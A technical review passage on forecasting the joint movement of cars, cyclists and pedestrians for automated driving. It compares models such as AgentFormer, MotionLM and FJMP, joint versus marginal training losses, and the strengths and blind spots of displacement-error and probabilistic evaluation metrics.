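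**Latent variables.** AgentFormer gives each road user a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, that stands for whatever past movement does not reveal, such as an intention to turn. Writing X for the past, Y for everyone's future and Z for all the codes, the model is

p(Y | X) = ∫ p(Y | Z, X) p(Z | X) dZ.

During training, a second network computes suitable codes from the true futures. When forecasting, the model generates codes from the past alone, and each new set gives a new scene. The basic model draws each road user's code separately, so the driver's and cyclist's codes may both make going first more likely. The decoder must then resolve the conflict, which it can do because it builds the paths one step at a time, using all the codes and everyone's earlier positions.

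MotionLM, the Waymo model from the previous section, forecasts movement one step at a time, the way a language model generates text. It divides possible displacements into 13 values along each of two axes, which gives a vocabulary of 169 moves. At two moves a second, an eight-second forecast for two road users is a sequence of 32 moves. An attention mask keeps each move from depending on simultaneous or later ones. Seff and colleagues varied how often the two road users' forecasts could exchange information, from once at the start to twice a second. Joint accuracy generally improved with more frequent exchanges.

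**Influencers and reactors.** *M2I* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) splits a pair of road users into an influencer and a reactor. It makes a marginal forecast for the influencer, assuming the influencer ignores the reactor, and then a conditional forecast for the reactor. Multiplying the two gives the joint forecast, as in the previous section. Either road user can be the influencer, but the choice affects what the model learns and how people read the result. *FJMP* extends the idea to whole scenes with its graph of who influences whom. If the arrows in the graph form a loop, it deletes the least certain one, because no road user in a loop could be forecast first.

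For training, *FJMP* labels whoever reaches the point of conflict first as the influencer. This is easy to compute from recordings, but the first to arrive did not necessarily influence the other. A cyclist who lets a car pass arrives second and is labeled the reactor, even though the driver may have gone only because the cyclist slowed down.

*FJMP* was slightly more accurate than a similar model that forecasts everyone at once. Its final error was 2% lower on the INTERACTION dataset, and about 3% lower for interacting road users whom a constant-velocity model misplaced by at least five metres. Its main network uses attention but is a graph network rather than a Transformer. Its sequential forecasting can also become slow in a long queue, because each car's forecast depends on the forecast for the car in front.

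A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until realistic data remain. *MotionDiffuser* (2023) uses this method to forecast the paths of several road users. According to Distelzweig and colleagues in *Driving is a Game*, a Transformer encodes the scene, and the model then removes noise from all the paths together. If a car's path starts to show it going first, the next step can shift a cyclist's path towards waiting. Starting again from different noise can give a different outcome. The disadvantage is that the network has to run many times for each forecast.

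### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems mostly combine or extend these approaches. Of the systems in the previous section, *JAM* (2025) builds on marginal proposals, while *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) and *INTERACT* (2026) generate futures step by step. Zhao and colleagues condition their forecasts on a rough future path instead of an exact one. A car's turn signal, for example, is enough to suggest a left turn, so the method also works with human-driven vehicles, which have no plan to share.

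*Driving is a Game* (2025) adjusts marginal forecasts instead of training a joint model. In each round, it updates the weight of each possible path by

w_new = w_old · e^(cR),

where R is a reward that falls if the path collides with or comes too close to likely paths of others, and c is the confidence described in the previous section. Each path still has its own weight, however, instead of a weight for each combination of paths. If the outcome remains uncertain after the updates, multiplying the weights can still give some probability to both road users going first.

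These systems are hard to rank because the newer ones do not all address the same task. MotionLM led Waymo's benchmark for interacting pairs when it came out in 2023, but Schlamp and colleagues measured errors at one roundabout, and *Driving is a Game* and *INTERACT* scored how well a simulated car drove. A better driving score may come from the planner rather than from the forecasts.

### How the loss makes a forecast joint

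Suppose a model outputs K numbered futures, and e(n, k) is the error for road user n in future k. A marginal loss takes the best future for each road user separately and adds up the errors:

L_marginal = Σₙ minₖ e(n, k).

A joint loss adds up the errors within each future and then takes the best future:

L_joint = minₖ Σₙ e(n, k).

The only difference is the order of the sum and the minimum. Swapping these two operations in Scene Transformer's code changes what the numbered futures mean.

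Imagine that the cyclist rode on and the driver gave way. Two models each predict two futures, with the errors below in metres.

| Model and future | Car's error | Cyclist's error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, future 1: both wait | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Model A, future 2: both go | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Model B, future 1: cyclist goes first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Model B, future 2: car goes first | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

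Model A has a marginal loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, which is better than model B's 1.4, even though model A predicted only a stand-off and a collision. Its joint loss is 6.5, against 1.4 for model B. The marginal loss takes the car's path from one future and the cyclist's path from the other, so training with it doesn't encourage the model to make the two paths within each numbered future compatible. The joint loss can never be lower than the marginal loss, because choosing one future for everyone is more restrictive than choosing separately for each road user.

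Ngiam and colleagues trained Scene Transformer with each loss and tested both versions on Waymo's recordings. The table gives the average distance error in metres over eight seconds, for the best of six forecasts. The whole-scene errors come from pairs of interacting road users and the separate errors come from a different set of scenes, so only errors of the same type can be compared.

| Score and training loss | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
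|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scene error, marginal loss | 2.08 | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Whole-scene error, joint loss | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| Separate error, marginal loss | 1.17 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Separate error, joint loss | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1.61 |

Joint training cut the whole-scene error by 13% to 15%, but raised the error measured separately for each road user by 30% for vehicles and about 50% for pedestrians. A jointly trained model has to cover everyone's options with six whole-scene futures, whereas a marginally trained model can use six forecasts for each road user. Developers who rank models by separate error will therefore tend to choose the one whose forecasts fit together less well. Part of the whole-scene gain may come from how the researchers combined the marginal forecasts. For each pair of road users, they formed all 36 combinations and kept the six with the highest product of probabilities,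 which again assumes that the two move independently.

The two losses can also work together. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) kept AgentFormer's network unchanged and added a joint term to its loss. On recordings of pedestrians, whole-scene errors fell by 7% and predicted collisions by 16% compared with the best earlier method. AgentFormer already decoded everyone together, so a joint decoder alone had not produced the best joint results. It can be hard to tell from a paper which loss a model used. Yuan and colleagues print one of AgentFormer's losses as a minimum over whole scenes, but Weng and colleagues write the same term as a sum of separate minimums.

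MotionLM is trained to raise the probability of the moves that road users actually made, given everyone's earlier moves. It learns a joint distribution this way, so its loss doesn't need to take the minimum error over several predicted futures.

Schlamp and colleagues' model produces only one future, and with K = 1 the two losses are identical. But the model averages over possible futures, because it minimises the squared error in position and the mean has the lowest expected squared error. If a cyclist has a 70% chance of covering 5 metres in the next second and a 30% chance of braking and covering 3, the best single forecast by this measure is 4.4 metres. The output describes one compatible scene only if the average is something people might actually do.

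### Coordinates and road-user classes

The input coordinates depend on where the software places the origin. In a scene-centred system, all road users share one origin. AgentFormer uses their average position, and Scene Transformer uses the automated vehicle for Waymo's data. The network encodes the scene once, and its forecasts are easy to compare because they use the same coordinates. But a right turn from the north and a right turn from the east have different coordinates, so the network has to learn that they are the same manoeuvre.

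Ngiam and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly rotating training scenes by up to 90 degrees in either direction and removing some of the surrounding road users. Together, the two changes lowered the average error from 1.30 to 1.18 metres for vehicles, from 0.69 to 0.59 for pedestrians and from 1.29 to 1.15 for cyclists.

A road-user-centred system places the origin at each road user in turn and aligns the axes with that user's heading. Both right turns then look the same from the start. MotionLM works this way, so it has to encode the surroundings again for every road user it forecasts. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of road users, or with its square if the model also represents each pair separately. This is manageable for the two road users in Waymo's interaction benchmark but harder for forty at a busy junction.

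Fixed coordinates help a roadside system that covers only one site, because a given position is always on the same crossing or entry lane. The model can therefore learn how people behave there without a map. For the same reason, it is unlikely to work at another roundabout without new training.

Models also differ in how they use a road user's class (pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle). The simplest method is to add the class to the input vector and use one network for all road users. *FJMP* also uses the classes of both road users in a pair when it predicts which one will influence the other, so its prediction can differ depending on whether a cyclist or a car is approaching a pedestrian. *BiFF* (2023) instead trains three separate models, for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, to produce its initial marginal forecasts. Separate models can specialise, but each has less data to learn from, which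 is a particular problem for cyclists because many datasets contain few of them.

Chen and Wang share most of their network across classes of road user and use class-specific components only in some parts, including the part that generates each road user's next position. They advise against a separate component for every ordered pair of classes, because the number of components grows with the square of the number of classes. Three classes need nine components, and six classes, such as vehicles plus the five kinds of vulnerable road user in the IMPTC recordings, would need 36.

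### How step-by-step errors build up

A step-by-step model uses its own forecasts as input, so a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Suppose a model overestimates a car's speed by 0.2 m/s. If the error stays the same, the forecast is 1 metre too far ahead after five seconds. If the error grows by 0.2 m/s with each one-second step, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3 metres too far ahead.

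An error in one road user's forecast can also cause errors in another's. If the model predicts that the car will be 3 metres too far ahead, it may place the car on the crossing and then predict that the cyclist will brake for it. The cyclist's forecast is then wrong too, even if the model has correctly learned how cyclists respond to cars. A joint model is more prone to this than one that forecasts each road user alone, because more of its forecasts depend on one another.

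Training can hide the problem because many developers use "teacher forcing", in which the model receives the true earlier positions at every step. This makes training faster and more stable, but in use the model has to rely on its own imperfect predicted positions, which it was not trained on. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, Schlamp and colleagues' model learns to forecast one second ahead and then runs five times in a row. The final error of the version without exit information grew from 0.14 metres at one second to 2.99 metres at five.

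Accumulation does not account for all of that growth, because the more distant future is harder for any model to predict. Scene Transformer produces the whole path at once, without feeding its forecasts back, yet the final error of its marginal version for vehicles rose from 0.56 metres at three seconds to 2.48 metres at eight. To isolate the effect of accumulation, researchers would have to run a step-by-step model twice, once on its own forecasts and once with the true positions supplied at each step.

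Chen and Wang reduce exposure bias by training on a randomly varying mix of true and predicted positions. They also penalise complicated patterns of influence between road users, so that the model keeps fewer unnecessary links and errors spread less from one road user to another. AgentFormer's decoder runs on its own output during training, which takes longer but prepares it to do the same when forecasting. Seff and colleagues suspect that MotionLM's limited vocabulary also helps, because rounding each move to one of 169 options removes some of the small errors that would otherwise build up.

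A decoder that produces all future positions at once avoids feeding errors back into later predictions, but it loses the order of events within the forecast. As described in the previous section, this allows a road user's predicted reaction to depend on moves that others make later. With current methods, there is a reason to accept some accumulated error from step-by-step decoding when a planner needs realistic reactions, especially over the first few seconds, when the errors are still small and braking can still prevent a collision.

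## What displacement error measures and what it leaves out

Displacement error is the straight-line distance between a road user's predicted position and actual position at the same moment. To measure it, researchers give a model the first part of a traffic recording, have it predict the next few seconds, and compare its predictions with the rest of the recording. This is an open-loop test because the road users in the recording cannot react to the predictions.

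Suppose a model forecasts a cyclist's position once a second for four seconds, and its errors are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is 1.0 metre and the final displacement error (FDE) is 2.0 metres.

### The formulas

Let e(n, k, t) be the distance between the predicted and actual positions of road user n at time step t in forecast k, with N road users, K forecasts and T time steps in total. ADE and FDE measure the error of a single forecast, so k can be omitted for them.

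| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| ADE | (1/NT) Σₙ Σₜ e(n, t) |
| FDE | (1/N) Σₙ e(n, T) |
| minADE | (1/NT) Σₙ minₖ Σₜ e(n, k, t) |
| minFDE | (1/N) Σₙ minₖ e(n, k, T) |
| JADE | (1/NT) minₖ Σₙ Σₜ e(n, k, t) |
| JFDE | (1/N) minₖ Σₙ e(n, k, T) |
| Miss rate | share of road users with minₖ e(n, k, T) above 2 m |

minADE and minFDE use the best-fitting of the K forecasts for each road user separately, then sum the errors, while JADE and JFDE sum the errors across the scene for each forecast and then take the lowest total. The marginal and joint losses differ in the same way. The 2-metre limit for a miss comes from Argoverse 2. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) reports that Waymo's benchmark instead uses a rectangle around the actual end point, aligned with the road user's heading there and sized according to their speed when the forecast begins.

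Papers do not use these names consistently. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls JADE "minSADE". *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's dataset, calls the joint formula "minADE". Weng and colleagues write "ADE" for the best of 20 forecasts.

Weng and colleagues also write their formulas with squared distances, which would change the results. For example, errors of 1 and 3 metres average 2 metres, which is better than two errors of 2.1 metres. But the squared errors average 5 and 4.41 square metres, so the ranking reverses. Their tables are in metres, which suggests that they computed unsquared distances.

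### What an average can hide

Suppose a model forecasts the paths of 100 road users. Its error is 0.5 metres for each of the 98 who are walking along pavements or following their lanes, and 5 metres for each of the other two, a driver and a cyclist on conflicting paths. The average error is (98 × 0.5 + 2 × 5)/100 = 0.59 metres. A second model with an error of 0.6 metres for all 100 would rank lower on average error, even though it forecasts the paths of the driver and cyclist far more accurately.

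The choice of which road users to score can also reverse a ranking. Waymo's forecasting challenge scores about 7% of the paths in its dataset, selected to include interesting behaviour and a balance of road-user classes. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) tested three models on these paths and on the rest. For the selected vehicles, the average error was 3.89 metres for a constant-velocity model, 2.03 for a simple recurrent network, and 1.48 for MotionCNN, which had come third in the challenge. For the other vehicles, the errors were 0.64, 0.39 and 0.81 metres, which put MotionCNN last. This is probably mainly because MotionCNN was trained only on selected paths, while the recurrent network was trained on all of them. MotionCNN was also the only model allowed six forecasts per road user, which may explain part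 of its lead on the selected paths.

Errors often fall into a low group and a high group rather than clustering around the average. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the high group made up 5.9% to 42.3% of errors, depending on the model and the dataset.

Dangerous situations may be missing from the data altogether. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of widely used datasets left out collisions and near-collisions. The team used a driving simulator to record how people react to sudden hazards, then retrained MTR, a leading Transformer model, on the recordings. Its minADE was 1.94 metres, compared with 0.52 metres on ordinary Waymo scenes. Some of the difference reflects a harder task, because the datasets differ and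 drivers brake and swerve harder to avoid a crash. Even so, a low error on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a model can forecast emergencies well.

One remedy is to report the worst errors separately. *GContextFormer* (2025) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average error in the worst cases, up to a chosen share of the total. The result depends heavily on that share. In the example with 100 road users, CVaR is 5 metres for the worst 2% but 2.3 metres for the worst 5%. Avineri and colleagues count how often the error exceeds a threshold, and they describe this threshold as their own practical tolerance, not a safety limit. Neither method distinguishes a large error for a cyclist in front of the car from one for a van driving away.

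### Direction, timing and severity

A car is overtaking a cyclist with 0.8 metres between them. One forecast places the cyclist 1 metre too close to the kerb, and another 1 metre too far towards the car. Both have an ADE and FDE of 1 metre, but only the second puts the cyclist in the car's path, and a planner that relied on it would brake unnecessarily. If the cyclist instead swerves 1 metre towards the car, a forecast that the cyclist will ride straight on is also 1 metre off, and a planner that relied on it might cause a collision.

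Displacement error has the same problem when researchers use it to judge the ego vehicle's plans. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three planners with an expert driver in 151 difficult scenes. They used human labels and AI checks to determine whether each plan introduced a threat that the expert's path did not. The planner closest to the expert, with an ADE of 2.44 metres over five seconds, added a threat in 65% of scenes, while the furthest, at 2.62 metres, added one in 51%. These ADEs are so close that they barely distinguish the planners. Within a single planner's output, however, larger errors went with more threats, especially when the researchers measured error over five seconds instead of three.

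The importance of an error along the direction of travel depends on speed, which displacement error does not take into account. A 1-metre error changes the predicted arrival time by 0.07 seconds for a car at 50 km/h, 0.2 seconds for a cyclist at 5 m/s, and 0.7 seconds for a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s.

The formulas also do not account for how severe a collision would be. A car at 50 km/h has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 10 km/h, but the same error in forecasting the cyclist ahead of it counts equally at both speeds. The formulas also leave out body size, because they represent each road user as a single point. The predicted centres of a car and a cyclist can be 1.5 metres apart while their outlines overlap.

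### Best-of-K errors and joint errors

Suppose a model makes two forecasts of a scene with a driver and a cyclist. The first has an error of 0 metres for the driver and 4 metres for the cyclist, and the second has an error of 4 metres for the driver and 0 metres for the cyclist. The minADE is 0 metres because it averages the lowest error for each road user, even though neither forecast is correct for both. The JADE is 2 metres because it averages the errors within each forecast before taking the lowest result.

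Researchers working on vehicles had introduced joint errors by 2023, but papers on pedestrians rarely reported them. Weng and colleagues then compared seven models by both kinds of error. The pedestrian paths came from ETH/UCY, which has five scenes filmed from above, and the Stanford Drone Dataset, which was filmed over a university campus. On ETH/UCY, each model used 3.2 seconds of history to make 20 forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds.

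Joint errors were often about twice the marginal ones, and the models ranked differently on the two. MemoNet had the lowest average marginal error (minADE) on ETH/UCY, at 0.219 metres, but its joint error (JADE) was 0.428 metres. AgentFormer had a slightly higher minADE of 0.233 metres but the lowest JADE of the seven models, at 0.384 metres.

The gap between the two kinds of error was largest in crowds. In the emptiest scene, which averaged 1.4 pedestrians, AgentFormer's minADE was 0.451 metres and its JADE was 0.482 metres. In the busiest, which averaged 25.7, its minADE was 0.254 metres and its JADE was 0.622 metres. Part of this gap is due to the number of people, because when 26 people each have several options, none of 20 scene forecasts is likely to be right for everyone, even if the model represents their interactions perfectly. A high ratio of JADE to minADE therefore doesn't prove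 that a model handles interaction badly.

The joint loss term described in the previous section cut AgentFormer's JADE by 7% and its collision rate by 16%. The collision rate is the average share of pedestrians whose predicted path came within 20 centimetres of someone else's. The table gives these and other results on ETH/UCY, with errors in metres.

| Measure | Original training | With joint term |
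|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.233 | 0.245 |
| JADE | 0.384 | 0.357 |
| JFDE | 0.749 | 0.672 |
| Collision rate | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The joint term also raised minADE by 5%, and the collision rate was still about ten times the real pedestrians' rate of 0.005 under the same definition. The paper's table labels its two collision rates inconsistently, but the second appears to be for the scene forecast closest to what happened. That rate rose from 0.148 to 0.159. The tests included only pedestrians, so they do not show how much joint training helps when cars and cyclists are involved.

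JADE shares ADE's problems of averaging errors and ignoring their direction. If a driver and a cyclist are each 1 metre from their predicted positions, JADE is 1 metre whether the forecast shows them passing safely or colliding.

### Probabilities and the single recorded future

Suppose a cyclist at a junction has a 0.7 probability of riding on and a 0.3 probability of stopping. Two models each predict both paths, but one gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99. The models have the same minADE and JADE because neither formula includes the probabilities, but a planner relying on the second model would treat stopping as almost certain.

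For models that generate forecasts by random sampling, a best-of-K score can actually favour the wrong probabilities. Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, analysed the case of two possible outcomes. If the cyclist rides on with probability q, and the model draws K forecasts that each say "rides on" with probability p, the chance that none of them matches what happens is

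q(1 − p)ᴷ + (1 − q)pᴷ.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero shows that the best score comes from

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(K − 1)).

With K = 2, the best p is the true probability q. With K = 6 and q = 0.9, the best p is about 0.61. A model using the true value of 0.9 would miss the outcome 5.3% of the time, while one using 0.61 would miss it only 0.8% of the time because it draws the rare outcome more often. With K = 20, the best p is 0.53, and it approaches 0.5 as K grows, whatever the true probability is. The researchers also show that the best-of-K error falls towards zero as K grows, as long as the model gives every possible future some chance.

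With K = 1, a model scores best by always predicting the more likely outcome, so a planner would never get a warning about the other one. Scoring only the best of several forecasts is a reasonable response, but a planner cannot know in advance which forecast will be best. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) describes variants called aveADE and aveFDE, which instead average the error over all of a model's forecasts.

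A recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. If the cyclist rode on, a forecast that the cyclist might stop will look wrong, even if 30% of cyclists in that position would have stopped. Many similar encounters can show whether the probabilities are right, but the rare outcomes that matter for safety may occur only a few times in a dataset. Weng and colleagues mention one dataset, Forking Paths, that provides several futures for the same starting scene.

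### What benchmarks report now

The two best-known benchmarks for road traffic no longer rank models by plain minADE or minFDE. Knoche and colleagues report that Argoverse 2 uses Brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave to the forecast that ends closest to the true position. If that forecast ends 1 metre away, the score is 1.09 with p = 0.7 and 1.98 with p = 0.01. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a model can still offset a badly wrong probability with a slightly better end point.

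Waymo's main ranking uses soft mAP, a version of mean average precision. A forecast counts as correct if it ends within the rectangle around the true end point and no forecast with higher confidence does. "Soft" means that extra forecasts in the same rectangle do not count as errors. The score combines precision (the share of forecasts that are correct) and recall (the share of road users with a correct forecast) over all confidence levels. The benchmark calculates it separately for different types of movement, such as driving straight on, turning left and standing still, and averages the results to keep the most common movements from dominating the score.

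Clustering forecasts tightly around the most likely future improves distance scores, while soft mAP and miss rate benefit from a wider spread. Knoche and colleagues showed this conflict with a single trained model by selecting six end points from its predicted distribution to suit one type of score, then selecting six again to suit the other.

| How the six end points were chosen | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
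|---|---|---|---|
| To cover many rectangles | 0.502 | 0.090 | 1.33 m |
| To minimise distance | 0.165 | 0.120 | 1.03 m |

Both rows are results from the same trained model. One model may therefore rank above another because of how its developers chose the six paths, not because it forecasts better.

These main rankings are still marginal. Seff and colleagues describe a separate Waymo interactive challenge, in which a model has to give six joint forecasts with probabilities for two labelled road users. The distance errors apply to both road users together. *JointMotion* (2024) follows the same division, reporting joint scores on the interactive parts of the Waymo and Argoverse 2 data and marginal scores on the regular parts. Marginal errors are still common outside these benchmarks. *DeepUrban* (2026), which uses aerial recordings, reports ADE and FDE for each road user and adds a collision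 score.

### Alternatives and their weaknesses

Collision rates measure whether predicted paths are compatible. They depend on how close two paths must come to count as a collision, and the 20-centimetre threshold used for pedestrians is less than the width of a body. A model can also lower its collision rate, like the overlap rate in MotionLM's tests, by predicting that everyone will stop. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting paths through roadworks, interprets its safety scores alongside displacement error because a path that is too short can look safe.

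Minimising predicted collisions can be dangerous, because real road users sometimes collide, and a model that never predicts a collision gives a planner no warning of one. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on uneventful traffic learn to predict "friendlier" behaviour than drivers will meet.

Likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to what happened. It is usually reported as the negative logarithm, −ln p, so lower is better. If the cyclist rides on, a model that gave this a probability of 0.7 scores 0.36, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.61. A model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. But a few events that the model gave very low probability can dominate the average, and if a model outputs only a few exact paths, calculating the likelihood requires an assumption about the spread around each path.

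Shahroudi and colleagues recommend the energy score, which uses distances and also favours the true probabilities. *Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (2022) gives the formula

ES(P, x) = E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where x is the actual path and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P. The first term is the average error, and the second offsets it for a forecast that is spread out. If riding on and stopping lead to positions 4 metres apart, and the cyclist rides on 70% of the time, a model that says 70% has an expected score of 0.84 metres. A model that says 99% has an expected score of 1.18, and one that says 50% gets 1.00.

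Such guarantees hold for the expected score, which a real test can only estimate from a limited number of cases. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), a general study of forecasting, found that in realistic tests, common scores of this kind could fail to distinguish the true distribution from seriously flawed forecasts.

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. *CoSel* (2026) checks a predictor's collision risks in two simulated towns. When the car used its own detections and those of roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an actual frequency of 0.24, and 0.75 to 0.57, so the predictor overestimated risk in this range. It underestimated risk at the low end. With the car's own detections alone, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero led to a collision, and adding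 the roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%. The overall calibration error was almost the same in both cases, at 0.074 and 0.073, which shows that this average, like displacement error, can hide a dangerous failure.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. If 10% of pedestrians waiting at a kerb step out, a model that assigns each of them a 10% chance is calibrated, but it does not help a driver tell who will step out. Calibrated marginal forecasts can also combine into impossible scenes. If the car and the cyclist each go first half the time, combining their separate forecasts can produce a scene in which both go first. Calibration has received much less attention in motion forecasting than other aspects of uncertainty, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). *AeroCast* (2026) adds that the probabilities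 from most models that produce several forecasts are tested only indirectly, through best-of-K errors or measures of diversity.

Traffic-safety researchers have long used two measures of how close an encounter came to a collision. Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. If a car at 13.9 m/s is 20 metres behind a cyclist travelling in the same direction at 5 m/s, it is closing at 8.9 m/s, so the time to collision is 20/8.9 = 2.2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears that point after 3.2 seconds and a car reaches it after 4.0, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

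Comparing these times in the forecast and the recording shows how a position error changes the predicted safety margin. If the forecast places the cyclist 2 metres too far back, the predicted gap shrinks by 0.4 seconds, to half its true size. If it places the car 2 metres too far forward, the gap shrinks by only 0.14 seconds.

Time to collision relies on the constant-velocity assumption that forecasting models are meant to improve on, and it is undefined for two road users who would narrowly miss each other. Post-encroachment time is undefined if one of them stops before the crossing point. Neither measure includes impact speed, and a short gap may be normal between people who have seen each other and agreed who goes first.

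Planner-weighted errors give more weight to the road users who matter most to the ego vehicle. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, learn a cost function from recorded driving and work out how sensitive the cost is to each predicted position. They then multiply each road user's error by a weight based on that sensitivity:

weighted error = (1/N) Σₙ f(gₙ) · error(n),

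where gₙ is the sensitivity for road user n. In one simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle both had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that steered away. For the vehicle's actual path it was 0.57. The weight was 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeded that of the actual path, which gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second.

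With this choice of weight, an error counts for more only if the forecast makes a road user look more threatening than they are. If the model predicts that a cyclist will stay clear and the cyclist then enters the car's path, the weight remains 1, although this error is more likely to cause a collision. Ivanovic and Pavone used a cost function rather than a particular planner because a score based on one planner would mix the planner's faults with those of the forecasts, and other developers might use a different planner. But the weights still depend on what someone chooses to put in the cost function.

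Da and colleagues combine distance error with the area over which a model's forecasts spread, and give the spread more weight in complicated scenes. But forecasts that run through a building would also increase this area, so a larger area does not mean that the extra forecasts are plausible. Other researchers score how well a model predicts whether a crossing will be occupied or which road user will go first. Some measure how well a simulated car drives when it uses the forecasts.

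### The case for displacement error

Displacement error can be calculated from predicted and actual positions alone, without choosing a planner, a body size or a cost function. Anyone with the same forecasts and recordings can quickly reproduce the result on an ordinary computer. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues criticise averages but accept that they make models easy to compare and that a lower error shows a model to be more accurate on average. Da and colleagues consider distance errors often sufficient in simple scenes such as steady motorway traffic. Very large errors matter whatever other measures are used, because a forecast that puts a cyclist 10 metres from the true position would probably predict a conflict correctly only by luck.

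Displacement errors can be compared fairly only when the test conditions are the same. The forecasts must cover the same length of time, which may be 2.4 seconds in one test and eight in another, and the error must be taken from the best of the same number of forecasts, which may be six or 20. Results on the Stanford Drone Dataset are often in image pixels, so they cannot be compared with results in metres. Papers that use the same dataset may still test differently. For their comparison, Weng and colleagues had to retrain Trajectron++ because a bug had given the published version access to data it should not have had. They also retrained another model because its developers had sampled one scene at a different rate and split another differently between training and testing.

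## Accuracy on recorded traffic, by class and place

A model's average error on a dataset mostly reflects the road users who are most common in it. In Argoverse 2, a large set of recordings made from vehicles, 91.7% of the road users that models have to forecast are vehicles, 6.4% are pedestrians and 1.9% are cyclists. In View-of-Delft Prediction, recorded in the historic centre of Delft, 30.8% are vehicles, 50.5% are pedestrians and 18.8% are cyclists (Prutsch and Possegger, *Learning to Predict Mixed-Traffic Trajectories in Urban Scenarios from Little Training Data*, 2025). If a model's average error were 0.70 metres for every class and its error for cyclists then doubled, its overall average error would rise to 0.71 metres with the Argoverse 2 shares and to 0.83 metres with the Delft shares.

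Argoverse 2 still contains more cyclists than the Delft dataset, about 4,600 against 347, because it is much larger, with 249,900 scenarios against 1,850. But its pedestrians and cyclists move in less varied ways. When Prutsch and Possegger plotted random samples of paths from both datasets, most pedestrians and most cyclists in Argoverse 2 went straight, while those in Delft turned and wandered more.

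A benchmark's rules also affect which road users it includes. Argoverse 2 requires five seconds of history for each road user it scores, which leaves only 1,572 pedestrians in its validation set. *Snapshot* cut the history to one second and moved a seven-second window along the same recordings, which produced more than a million pedestrian samples.

### Whether each class needs its own model

In 2024, Boekema and colleagues tested three forecasting methods on the Delft data, using six different splits into training and test sets. PGP chooses routes along a graph of lanes, P2T works from an image of the map, and the third, a standard tracking method called a Kalman filter, assumes constant velocity. PGP did best overall, followed by the Kalman filter and then P2T. The filter did relatively well for vehicles, which mostly drove straight along their lanes, but was clearly worse than PGP for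 pedestrians and cyclists.

When PGP was trained only on nuScenes, where vehicles dominate, its minADE in Delft was about 23 times that of the version trained on Delft data. Since PGP scores 0.46 metres on the Delft leaderboard, this implies an average error of more than 10 metres over three seconds. Predicting that everyone would stand still would probably have been more accurate, so unfamiliar behaviour is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The nuScenes data were still useful, because training on them first and then on Delft gave an error 32% lower than training on Delft alone.

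A year later, Boekema and colleagues compared four versions of PGP to find out which parts of a model should differ between pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. PGP's decoder chooses a route and then turns it into a path.

| Version | Map | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Vehicle map for all | Shared | Shared |
| PGP-D | Vehicle map for all | Shared | One per class |
| PGP-ED | Vehicle map for all | One per class | One per class |
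| PGP-EDG | One per class | One per class | One per class |

Some versions also trained first on the lower-quality lidar tracks mentioned earlier, which added 91% more vehicles, 183% more cyclists and 122% more pedestrians to the training set.

PGP-EDG had the lowest error for every class, with or without the extra data. Separating only some of the parts gave mixed results. With the extra data, PGP-EDG's minADE for the best of ten forecasts was 22.2% lower than the original PGP's for pedestrians, 20.0% lower for cyclists and 18.2% lower for vehicles. The same changes reduced the errors of a second model, TNT, by 11% to 12%.

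Only part of this improvement comes from treating the classes differently. Without the extra data, the reduction for pedestrians was 14.8%. Three separate networks also have more parameters than one, and the study did not test a shared network of the same total size. The vehicle result covers only vehicles travelling at up to 10 m/s, because the training set had too few faster ones. None of the versions predicted that a cyclist who had just turned into a one-way street would pull over for an oncoming vehicle.

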